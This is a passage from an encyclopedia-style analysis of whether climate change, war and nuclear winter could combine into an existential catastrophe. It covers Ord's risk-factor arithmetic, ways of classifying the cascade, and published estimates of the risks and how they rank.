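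the amount by which the risk could grow if the factor got as bad as possible. Ord adds that anyone deciding where to put a little extra effort should look at how steeply the risk rises with the factor at its present level, since few people can hope to remove a factor altogether.

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said he thought that guaranteeing no such war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. That is much more than the risk he gave for asteroids, although his list of existential risks includes asteroids and not great-power war.

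Those reasons depend on what governments in the imagined world know. Governments that knew no war was coming could disarm and cooperate, but if the button prevented war without anyone noticing, they would keep arming against each other, and much of the benefit would be lost.

The formulas also leave open whether a conditional probability describes the effect of changing something or of learning something. Ord drew this distinction in his later talk when he explained why the risk from climate change looked lower than before. Cutting emissions had reduced the risk, while newer estimates of climate sensitivity had only shown that it was smaller all along. Similarly, learning that the great powers will not fight this century would suggest that their governments are competent and fairly cautious, which would be good news about much besides war. An estimate of how much good it would do to prevent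 war should exclude that extra good news.

Ord thought that climate change was probably a risk factor too, though through a much less dramatic mechanism than a drought that starts a war. He described climate change as a strain on relations within and between countries that uses up some of their capacity to deal with other problems. He treated this contribution separately from the risk that warming could ruin humanity directly, and guessed that the contribution was perhaps somewhat larger than the direct risk.

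### How overlapping risks combine

Under Ord's rules for combining risks, the total is no lower than the largest single risk and no higher than the sum of the risks. Within those limits, it depends on how often the catastrophes would occur in the same possible futures. If one risk is 10%, another is 20%, and the two could never happen together, the total is 30%. If they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total is 28%. If the 10% catastrophe could happen only in futures where the 20% one also happens, the total is 20%.

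The overlap also determines how much removing one of the risks lowers the total. Removing the 10% risk would lower it by 10 percentage points in the first case, by 8 in the second and by nothing in the third. These differences are large only when the risks are large. For independent risks of 0.1% and 0.2%, the total is 0.2998%, which is almost the same as 0.3%.

Correlation lowers the total risk from events that are each existential catastrophes, but it raises the risk from disasters that are existential only in combination. Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.01%. If the first makes the second ten times as likely, that probability rises to 0.1%. The correlation therefore multiplies the existential risk by ten if only the two together would be existential, whereas it slightly reduces the risk, from 1.99%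 to 1.9%, if either alone would be.

Ord used similar arithmetic against "double catastrophes". If two independent events each have a one-in-100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000, so he called the combination second order and said it matters only if the two are strongly correlated. In one example, he gave climate change a one-in-20 chance of being extreme and assumed that extreme climate change would multiply some other risk by ten. On average, that other risk would then be 1.45 times its normal size. For natural pandemics, which he put at about one in 10,000 a century, climate change would add less than one in 20,000. Ord said he had found it hard to make such numbers large, but that few people had tried and nobody had really challenged him.

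The objection is much stronger against extreme warming than against warming in general. The central forecast is for about 2 to 3 °C of warming, so a nuclear war this century would almost certainly take place in a damaged climate, without any other improbable event having to occur. Ord thinks that even a moderate amount of climate change might raise the largest risks, which for him are advanced AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. The size of a risk factor depends heavily on the size of the risks it multiplies, and Ord thinks nuclear war is a much smaller existential risk than either of those.

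### An illustrative calculation

A simplified version of the earlier calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how these ideas apply to the cascade. Suppose that without climate damage there is a 10% chance this century of a war between nuclear-armed states, and a 1% chance that such a war ends in an unrecoverable collapse. The 1% is the chance that the war leads to large-scale nuclear use, famine, collapse and a failure to rebuild. Suppose climate damage raises the two chances to 11% and 2%.

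| Effect of climate damage | Chance of war | Chance that war ends in unrecoverable collapse | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| On war only | 11% | 1% | 0.11% |
| On recovery only | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| On both | 11% | 2% | 0.22% |

Climate damage adds 0.12 percentage points. The higher chance of war alone accounts for 0.01, and the poorer prospects of recovery alone account for 0.10. The remaining 0.01 arises because the extra wars are also harder to recover from.

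In Ord's terms, climate damage contributes 0.12 points. If the damage could at worst double, raising the chances to 12% and 3%, the risk would be 0.36% and the potential 0.14 points. But the contribution of 0.12 points is measured against a world with no climate damage, which is no longer achievable. If governments could at best halve the damage, leaving chances of 10.5% and 1.5%, the risk would fall only to about 0.16%, and the contribution would be about 0.06 points. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore report contributions that differ by a factor of two if they use different minimums, so anyone reporting a contribution needs to state the minimum.

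War contributes the entire 0.22 points, since nothing else in this example leads to catastrophe. Adding the 0.12 points from climate damage gives 0.34, which is more than the total risk. Both figures are correct, but the sum counts some catastrophes twice, because all those that would disappear without climate damage would also disappear without war. Eliminating war after climate damage would reduce the risk by only 0.10 points, and eliminating climate damage after war would not reduce it at all. Ord made the same point about risk factors in general, saying that their shares "don't have to add to one".

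Some methods divide the total into shares that do add up. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed one in the 1950s for dividing what a group had earned together. Applied here, it averages the risk that removing each cause would prevent over the two possible orders of removal. War would get the average of 0.22 and 0.10, or 0.16, and climate damage the average of 0.12 and 0, or 0.06, which together make 0.22. But neither share is the amount of risk that removing that cause alone would prevent, so Ord's contributions are better for choosing what to work on, while Shapley's shares are better for a pie chart.

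### Counting the same disaster twice

Whether the fifth premise is true depends on what forecasters had in mind. The table shows the result of adding an estimate of nuclear risk to an estimate of climate risk. It uses the same invented numbers and assumes that warming cannot end humanity's prospects directly.

| | Climate estimate covers direct harm only | Climate estimate includes harm through war and recovery |
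|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear estimate ignores climate damage** | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10% (0.12 missing) | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22% (correct) |
| **Nuclear estimate allows for climate damage** | 0.22 + 0 = 0.22% (correct) | 0.22 + 0.12 = 0.34% (0.12 counted twice) |

The premise is true only in the top left cell. In the bottom right cell, the opposite mistake is counting the cascade twice. Someone persuaded by the cascade argument could easily do this by adding something for the climate to a careful estimate of nuclear risk.

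Forecasters' estimates belong in different columns. Halstead's report on climate change covers war between great powers at length, so adding his conclusion to an estimate of nuclear war from all causes would count some wars twice. Beard and Kemp complained that others had asked only about the direct effects of warming, which would put those estimates in the left-hand column. It is harder to tell which row an estimate belongs in. A forecaster who gives a single number for nuclear war presumably means nuclear war in the world as it will be, including its changed climate. But few people who estimate nuclear risk describe how they allowed for a warmer climate in the decades after the war, and they could easily leave it out without noticing.

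The fifth premise would therefore be false for a consistent forecaster, and it can be true only because actual forecasters failed to consider something. That makes it a weaker claim than the others, since a forecaster could fix the omission by thinking for longer. It also means nobody can settle the premise for all forecasters at once.

The answer can also differ between the two ways climate change enters the chain, by making war more likely and by making recovery harder. A forecaster who starts from how often wars broke out in the past has already included the effect of drought and heat at past temperatures, and has missed only the extra effect of further warming, which is the smaller part in the example. But no past record includes a recovery from a global nuclear war, so a forecaster has to imagine one, and may well assume a familiar climate. If the fifth premise is true of many published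 estimates, the most likely reason is that they omit climate change's effect on recovery.

### Three ways to classify a cascade

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how to classify a cascade. On what may be called the factor view, nuclear war is the existential risk, and climate change and international conflict are factors that make it worse. On the compound view, the combination is a risk of its own, because none of its parts would be enough alone. On the single-risk view, the question is badly posed, because humanity faces one overall risk to which many things contribute.

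The factor view is close to Ord and Halstead's. Its great advantage is that it keeps the list of risks short and free of overlaps. Each possible catastrophe is listed under the event that does the decisive damage, and anything that makes that event more likely or worse is a factor. A list with both "nuclear war" and "climate–nuclear cascade" would count some catastrophes twice, as a list of causes of death would count some deaths twice if it included both lung cancer and smoking.

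The compound view has its own label, which the encyclopedia-style entry *Compound existential risk* applies to combinations of events that need not be existential risks separately. In its example, climate change, besides any small existential risk it poses directly, might increase international tensions and so trigger an AI race. The writer Ozy Brennan had proposed a similar term, "combination existential risk", in 2019. Kemp's claim that no single hazard is an existential risk would make every existential risk a compound one.

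That last step is also the main difficulty. Almost every catastrophe needs several conditions. A nuclear war could starve the world only if governments had kept large arsenals, cities held enough fuel to burn, and billions of people depended on a few grain crops. If each necessary condition made a new existential risk, trade policy and building materials would count too, and the label would no longer distinguish anything. Defenders could reserve the term for combinations that are much more dangerous than their parts. In the invented example, removing climate damage would remove 0.12 of the 0.22 points of risk, and a share of more than half is a reasonable case for a separate name. If climate damage affected only the chance of war, it would account for 0.01 of 0.11 points, about a tenth, and the name would be hard to justify.

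The compound view can also avoid double counting, but only by reducing the entry for nuclear war. The list would have to show 0.10 points for nuclear wars that would have been catastrophic in any climate and 0.12 for catastrophes that also needed climate damage. Nobody examining a ruined world could tell which of the two had happened, much as a doctor usually cannot tell whether a particular smoker would have got lung cancer anyway.

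Arnscheidt and colleagues hold the single-risk view, though they write about global catastrophic risk and avoid the word "existential". They propose as a rule of thumb that people face "risk – not risks", and that the items on the usual lists contribute to this one risk. They criticise those lists, including Ord's, for treating a hazard as the whole of the risk and so neglecting vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. They make an exception for a few events that would cause destruction without working through human society, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space.

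They also see a limit in their own approach, which still describes risk as one or more hazards that strike with some probability. This fits badly when hazards interact, set each other off or build up slowly, and climate change does all three. Fifty years of gradually worsening relations between two governments do not have a date and a probability as a drought year does, and most of the damage that Ord expects from climate change is of this gradual kind.

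The single-risk view needs something like Ord's measure to be useful in practice, because people cannot tell from a total which contributors matter. Ord, in turn, described his list of risks as only one way of dividing the total. The two approaches therefore conflict less than their terms suggest. They differ mostly in where to begin. Ord starts from events that could themselves destroy humanity's potential and then looks for factors, while Arnscheidt and colleagues think that starting with those events leads researchers to overlook other contributors.

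Ord's measure also helps with a problem raised in *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote as an exercise in finding the book's weaknesses. They praised his mathematics of combined risks but thought he gave no clear way to use his several tests of importance together. They imagined one person who ranks AI first because its probability is highest, and another who ranks nuclear war first, partly because it could weaken humanity against other risks, and asked how the two could settle this without being arbitrary. On the point about weakening humanity, they could compare how much each risk contributes to the total. Nuclear war's contribution includes both the catastrophes it would cause directly and those it would make more likely by weakening the survivors, so nobody has to weigh the two against each other. Other tests, such as how soon a risk might strike, still need a separate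 judgement.

#### When climate damage only hinders recovery

Two cases show where the three views disagree. In one, the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war over a dispute unrelated to the climate. A billion people survive, and warming returns as the soot clears. The survivors fail to rebuild, but would have succeeded in the climate of 1900. This case matches the row of the illustrative calculation where climate damage affects only recovery. The risk in that row is 0.20%, half of it due to the climate.

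The factor view can account for this case if nuclear risk is defined to include everything from the outbreak of war to the failure to recover. Many people would define nuclear risk more narrowly, as the danger that a nuclear war begins, and climate change would then seem to contribute nothing to it. The compound view also fits, because the disaster required both war and climate damage. But the disaster is a coincidence of hazards, not a cascade, so it does not support the conclusion of the cascade argument.

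The single-risk view fits this case most easily, since it treats climate damage as a latent risk that the war makes active. But it can blur the difference between causing a war and making the aftermath worse, which need different remedies. A treaty on shared rivers might prevent a war that begins with drought, but it would do nothing for survivors trying to grow food in the heat.

#### When nobody uses a nuclear weapon

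In the other case, harvests fail repeatedly over a century. Exporters ban sales, poor states break up, civil wars spread across borders, and an epidemic moves through people whose hospitals have closed. Industry shrinks until nobody can maintain it, and later generations cannot restart it. This resembles the global collapse that Steel and colleagues described, except that it is permanent. Nuclear-armed states may fight in some of the wars, but none of them uses its nuclear weapons.

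The factor view has no place for this collapse if it treats climate and conflict only as factors acting on nuclear risk. Its defenders could count the collapse under climate change, but their climate estimate would then have to include indirect harm, and adding it to a nuclear estimate could count some of the risk twice. They could also count it under Ord's entries for other and unforeseen man-made risks, but those entries don't show that anyone considered this particular danger. Ord's formulas don't have this problem, because *X* stands for an existential catastrophe of any kind and the contribution of climate change would therefore include this one.

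This case suits the compound view best, because no single event in it could plausibly ruin humanity's prospects. The fifth premise is also clearly true here. If the chance of such a collapse were 0.02%, the total in the example would rise from 0.22% to 0.24%, and the contribution of climate damage would rise from 0.12 to 0.14 percentage points. An estimate of nuclear risk would omit the extra 0.02 points even if the forecaster had thought carefully about the climate, and so would an estimate of the direct effects of heat.

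The premise is true in this case, but the rest of the argument no longer applies, because a collapse without nuclear use would not cause nuclear winter, the only mechanism in the argument that could starve billions of people within two years. There is also no evidence for what the 0.02% figure should be. The food and political crises since 1945 all subsided, and a collapse that took a century would give people time to interrupt it. The single-risk view can include this case without modification, but it is no more help than the other views in estimating the case's probability.

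### Long chains and many chains

Sceptics often object that long chains are improbable. If each link has an even chance of holding, a chain of five has about a 3% chance and a chain of ten about one in a thousand. In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, one interviewer suggested that people overestimate such chains because each added detail makes the disaster easier to picture, although every extra event required can only make it less likely. Ord agreed that this might be happening but disliked the argument, because it is too easy to accuse an opponent of bias.

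Multiplying the probabilities of a cascade's links gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier links into account. Suppose each of five events has a 50% chance of happening by itself, but an 80% chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 20%, whereas multiplying the five separate probabilities gives about 3%. Wars, famines and failures of government tend to come together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk. But treating each link as nearly certain would also be a mistake, especially the link from climate to war between states, for which the evidence is weakest.

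Defenders of the cascade argument have a better reply, which is that many chains could end in nuclear war. A drought could lead there through a dispute over a river, a coup, a refugee crisis, a border clash or a mistaken radar warning in a tense week. Any one of these chains is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, but the same was true of the events that led to every past war. If 200 separate chains each had a one in 10,000 chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen is 2%. The low probability of a particular chain is therefore poor evidence that the outcome is unlikely.

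But in the cascade argument, all these chains pass through the same few events. In the illustrative calculation, every route to catastrophe goes through a war between nuclear-armed states (an 11% chance) and then an unrecoverable collapse (a 2% chance after such a war). The total cannot exceed 0.22%, however many ways the climate could contribute. If the estimates for 200 separate chains add up to 2%, either some of them are too high or the 0.22% is too low. Considering many chains helps in estimating the 11%, because someone who looks for a single story may give up when it seems far-fetched, but it does not justify adding anything to the total.

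Counting routes is also a poor way to reach the 11% itself. Many more chains lead from a drought to food aid, higher prices and a better harvest the next year than to war, so someone who lists only the ones that end in war will overestimate how likely war is. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating the chance of war from all causes, then how much climate change would alter that figure. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, for instance, uses forecasts, statistical models and arguments about particular dangers to estimate a chance of about one in three that a great-power war begins within roughly 30 years. A forecaster who starts from a figure like that does not need to decide which quarrel will start the war.

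The probability of a collapse without nuclear weapons is harder to limit in this way. The chains of events leading to it need share only the collapse itself and the failure to recover, and there is no record of global collapses from which to estimate how likely either is. The reply that there are many possible chains is stronger here, because a forecaster who rejects each one in turn may conclude that the total risk is zero. But it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk, since thousands of chains that each have a one in a billion chance still add up to only a few in a million.

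## Estimates of the risk and how it ranks against others

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the whole chain from climate disruption through war and nuclear use to permanent collapse. Researchers have estimated parts of it, such as the chance that climate change leads to a great-power war, or that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and some leave out the links between risks that the cascade argument is about.

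### Ord's list

The best-known figures are those Ord gave in *The Precipice* in 2020 for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
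| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The separate figures add up to about 19%, and would combine to about 18% if the risks were independent. Ord's total is a little under 17%. The gap could come from some overlap between the risks or from rounding.

Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird found this surprisingly confident for such a subject in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. A reader of Aird's post suggested that Ord had rounded many of his figures to the nearest power of ten, which changes a number by at most a factor of 3.2.

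How much of the ranking holds up depends on how large the errors are likely to be. If Ord's figure for nuclear war were three times too low and his figure for AI three times too high, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. If both were wrong by a factor of ten in those directions, the two risks would be equal at 1%. The order of nuclear war and climate change is much less secure, because Ord gave them the same figure and a small error in either would put one above the other.

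In 2024, Ord said that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Climate risk fell because of lower emissions forecasts and a narrower range for climate sensitivity. He thought nuclear risk had risen partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone expected when he was writing his book. He also pointed to the coming expiry of New START and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. He gave no new figures.

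These two changes have opposite effects on the risk from the cascade. If climate change's share of nuclear risk fell by a third while total nuclear risk rose by half, the nuclear risk due to climate change would stay the same.

### Halstead's model

Halstead made the most explicit attempt to estimate the existential risk that climate change poses by causing great-power wars. He first excluded wars between the United States and Russia or China, because he thinks climate change has hardly any influence on them, and assumed that all the risk came from India's rivalries with Pakistan and China.

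He then assumed that most of the existential danger from such a war would come from AI, engineered diseases and unforeseen technologies. Following Ord, he treated nuclear weapons as a small part of the total. War would increase the other dangers by, for example, pushing governments to race for new weapons and neglect safety.

Halstead lists several inputs to his pessimistic estimate:

- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan.
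- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between the two countries this century.
- War between them accounts for 10% of the AI risk that comes from great-power war, 30% of the biological risk, and 20% of the risk from other man-made causes.

Together, the first two inputs imply that climate change is responsible for about 6.7% of the risk of war between India and Pakistan. The first input is high by Halstead's standards because it relies on the economists' estimate of 50% more civil conflict at 2 °C, which he doubts. If that estimate is right, climate change would cause 50 of every 150 conflicts.

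As a rough illustration of the model, suppose great-power war accounts for a tenth of each of Ord's main risks, in line with his guess about the total. It would then contribute 1 percentage point of risk through AI, 0.33 through engineered pandemics and 0.53 through the two groups of other man-made risks. With Halstead's shares, about 0.31 points of this would come from war between India and Pakistan. Climate change would account for 6.7% of that, which is 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000.

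Halstead's pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000, which also covers the rivalry between India and China and rests on other pessimistic inputs. His best guess is about 1 in 100,000. He also built several models of the risk that warming kills everyone directly, and struggled to get that risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

Halstead's model is a poor test of the cascade argument. Most of its catastrophes come from AI and engineered disease, while the cascade argument depends on nuclear famine. The model also leaves out the effect of a damaged climate on recovery. Halstead acknowledges elsewhere that people rebuilding after a pandemic or nuclear war would face a less hospitable climate, but he doesn't quantify the effect.

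That omission could matter more than anything in the model. Even if climate change caused 6.7% of the risk of war between every pair of nuclear powers, it would account for less than 0.007 percentage points of Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war, or a risk of about 1 in 15,000. But if Ord's estimate ignores climate damage, and that damage would make a collapse a quarter more likely to be permanent, including it would add 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. The figure of a quarter is invented, but nobody has published a better one.

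In 2022, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimated the chance that climate change would itself cause extinction at roughly 1 in 10,000. It guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times larger, or about 1 in 1,000.

The factor of ten is the weak step in this estimate. Warming could be very unlikely to kill everyone through heat and still do a lot to cause wars or hinder recovery, so a low direct risk is little evidence of a low indirect one. Halstead's argument that large indirect effects usually come with large direct ones gives some support for a limit, but not for any particular number.

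80,000 Hours also thought climate change was less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or pandemics. Its figures therefore imply an extinction risk of more than 1% from nuclear war. Ord's figure for climate change is about the same, but his figure for nuclear war is at most a tenth as high.

### War between great powers

Stephen Clare studied great-power war for the charity Founders Pledge and published his estimates in 2022. He gave a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, counting the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and the chance of a war that could kill everyone at 0.1% to 1%.

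Clare put the risk of an existential disaster of any kind from great-power war higher, at 1% to 2%. His estimate includes wars that leave civilisation too weak to survive a later disaster, so it counts some of the combinations emphasised in the cascade argument. He left out the harm that international tension does without a war, because he was too unsure of its size. The estimate has no separate step for climate change.

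Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter, taking the main climate studies at face value. Clare used about 5% in his own estimate because other scientists dispute those studies' findings on soot. He expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten as research improves.

Ord's guess of about 1.7 percentage points for great-power war is within Clare's range, but Clare knew Ord's book, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. 80,000 Hours later estimated the chance of war at about one in three within roughly 30 years. That implies a yearly risk more than twice Clare's, though the two estimates may not count exactly the same conflicts.

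### What forecasters and experts say

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

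The two groups were closest on nuclear war. These are the median answers for 2100, including those from a survey of college graduates:

| Outcome caused by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2% |

The experts' estimate is twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that superforecasters expected about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts about 1 in 15. These ratios are rough because the medians come from separate questions and only 13 nuclear experts answered. Still, the pattern supports the Forecasting Research Institute's suggestion that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter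 than about the chance of war.

The cascade argument is about unrecoverable collapse, which neither row measures. A collapse that left a billion people farming permanently would count as a catastrophe in the first row but not as extinction in the second. The chance of an unrecoverable collapse therefore lies between the two rows and depends on what share of nuclear catastrophes would be permanent. If 2% were, the chance based on the first row would be 0.08% to 0.16%, close to Ord's figure for nuclear war. If 10% were, it would be 0.4% to 0.8%.

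#### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts, superforecasters and a sample of the American public how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the 110 experts, 1% among the 41 superforecasters and 10% among the public. Spread over about 21 years, the expert and superforecaster medians come to roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

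Some earlier surveys gave much higher figures. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20%. No attack happened, but this is weak evidence against their estimate, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't occur. The question was also broader, because a single small bomb would have counted.

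Williams and colleagues also asked experts how particular events would change the risk. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and that an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk is 5%, it would be 10% with an invasion and about 3.3% without one, so the possibility of an invasion accounts for about 1.7 of the 5 percentage points. Experts thought war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk but gave it only a 5% chance, so it accounts for about 0.5 points.

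Climate change would have to raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe by half to account for as much of that risk as a possible invasion of Taiwan does, but the earlier calculations put its effect at a few per cent. These figures do not measure only cause and effect, because an invasion would also be a sign that deterrence was weaker than people had thought.

The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, so each would account for about 1 of the 5 points. One of the five is between India and Pakistan, and its share is much larger than the two countries' small arsenals suggest. If Halstead's pessimistic 6.7% is right, climate change would be responsible for about 0.07 of the 5 points through that rivalry. Many of the wars in question would kill 10 million people without causing a global famine.

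#### Why the two groups disagree

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which past events to count. Some started from zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year, which is too high to rule out much.

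They also disagreed about how dangerous the near misses had been and how far to trust nuclear winter research. Some suspected that many nuclear winter researchers also campaign for arms control, but could not tell whether the researchers' findings had led them to campaign or their campaigning had influenced their findings.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its views much after four months of debate in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

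By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had no clear relation to how worried people were about long-term risks. The results therefore don't show whether the 0.074% or the 0.55% estimate is more credible.

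Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule would predict peace between nuclear powers every year and would be right until a war began, so good short-term scores are weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance of a nuclear war.

### Whether the ranking has changed by 2026

AI ranked first in nearly all of these comparisons in 2020 and still does. Ord rated it a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. The gap was much smaller in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, each about five times the corresponding figure for nuclear war.

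Events since then suggest that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This faster progress weakens one reason for thinking that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, though it does not prove that the risk is higher.

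In March 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 points from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). All other causes, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, account for the remaining 2 points. AI's share of the total is 60%, the same as on Ord's list, but the total is less than a third of his.

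Specialists in AI safety give much higher totals. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. One commenter on the survey warned that people who think the danger is small rarely go to such meetings.

Newer figures for nuclear war are scarcer. A seminar at Harvard Kennedy School in October 2025 presented the same medians of 5% and 1% that Williams and colleagues had published a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear use and further escalation in hypothetical situations. More studies of this kind could eventually improve estimates of the second premise, since they focus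 on what happens once a crisis has begun.

Most rankings still put AI first and engineered pandemics well above nuclear war. The main change is that nuclear war now ranks above climate change. No published ranking lists a climate–nuclear cascade separately.

### Which estimates include the links

| Estimate | Figure | Links between risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, climate change (2020) | 0.1% in a century | Direct effects of warming; he considered its effect on other risks separately |
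| Ord, nuclear war (2020) | 0.1% in a century | War from any cause, with no separate figure for climate |
| Halstead, climate change through war (2022) | 0.001%, or 0.1% at worst | Climate to civil conflict to war; leaves out recovery |
| 80,000 Hours, climate change as a contributor (2022) | At most about 0.1% | All indirect effects, as a multiple of the direct risk |
| Clare, great-power war (2022) | 1% to 2% by 2100 | War combined with later disasters; climate has no step of its own |
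| Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear extinction (2022) | 0.074% or 0.55% by 2100 | War from any cause, with no separate figure for climate |
| Williams and colleagues, 10 million nuclear deaths (2024) | 1% or 5% by 2045 | Effects of political and military events on the risk |

The single figures for nuclear war do not depend on the assumption that climate and war are independent, though their published explanations contain little about climate. Halstead comes closer to assuming independence because he multiplies fixed shares. His result would be too low if the same bad harvests both caused civil conflict and made governments quicker to escalate.

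Adding Clare's figure to Ord's total would count many disasters twice, because Ord's total would already include most of the disasters in Clare's. Metaculus's total avoids this problem because forecasters answer a single question about extinction from any cause, but it cannot show how much climate change contributes.

### The case against such numbers

Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the definition of an existential catastrophe is vague applies to every estimate that uses it. Ord's figure is also still misread in the way Cremer and Kemp described. His one in six is the probability of any kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, by about 2120. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as his probability of human extinction by 2100. So does an Australian minister's speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), which defines extinction as the complete loss of the species.

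Answers can also depend on the wording of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Experts are probably less affected by wording, but they disagree widely too. A commenter on the 2026 survey calculated that, leaving out seven people, the middle 90% of answers about extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament ran from about one in a million to 37%.

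#### Too little evidence

In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) writes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, and that the consequences are also highly uncertain. Yet he states flatly that nuclear war is not an existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with that uncertainty. If nobody knows how bad the aftermath would be, the chance of permanent collapse is above zero, though it may be very small.

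titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blogger's analysis, argues that data can inform such estimates but are mostly unreliable in the range that matters. Deaths in war are a good example. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war that killed everyone would have to be some 30 times worse. Clare relied partly on the observation that war deaths roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by a constant factor.

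The result depends heavily on how much rarer deadlier wars are. If wars ten times as deadly are a third as common, about a fifth of wars worse than the Second World War would kill everyone. If they are a tenth as common, about one in thirty would. With Clare's 10% chance of a war worse than the Second World War, the chance of an extinction-level war would be 2% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. The pattern may not continue that far, since some people live in places that no army has a reason to attack.

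*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case against forecasts of extinction from AI. The objection is weaker against estimates of the chance of nuclear war, because there are eight decades of crises to study, but it is just as strong against estimates of whether humanity would recover from such a war.

#### Why the top of a ranking tends to be too high

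When researchers rank uncertain estimates, the risk at the top tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose two risks are both really 0.1%, and a researcher's estimate of each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 1%, which puts that risk at the top of the list or tied for it. The bias gets worse when the researcher compares more risks or has less evidence about them.

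This gives some reason to discount the figures for AI and unforeseen technology more than those for asteroids. It also applies to cascades, because anyone who imagines dozens of chains of disasters and then reports the most alarming one has probably overestimated its probability.

#### When a high risk weakens the case for acting

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of ending in catastrophe. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries.

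If the risk *r* is 20% in every century, humanity's expected future is 4 centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5. If *r* is 1%, the expected future is 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises it to 100. The gain is one century either way. When *r* is higher, there is more risk to remove this century, but later risks will probably cut short the future this protects.

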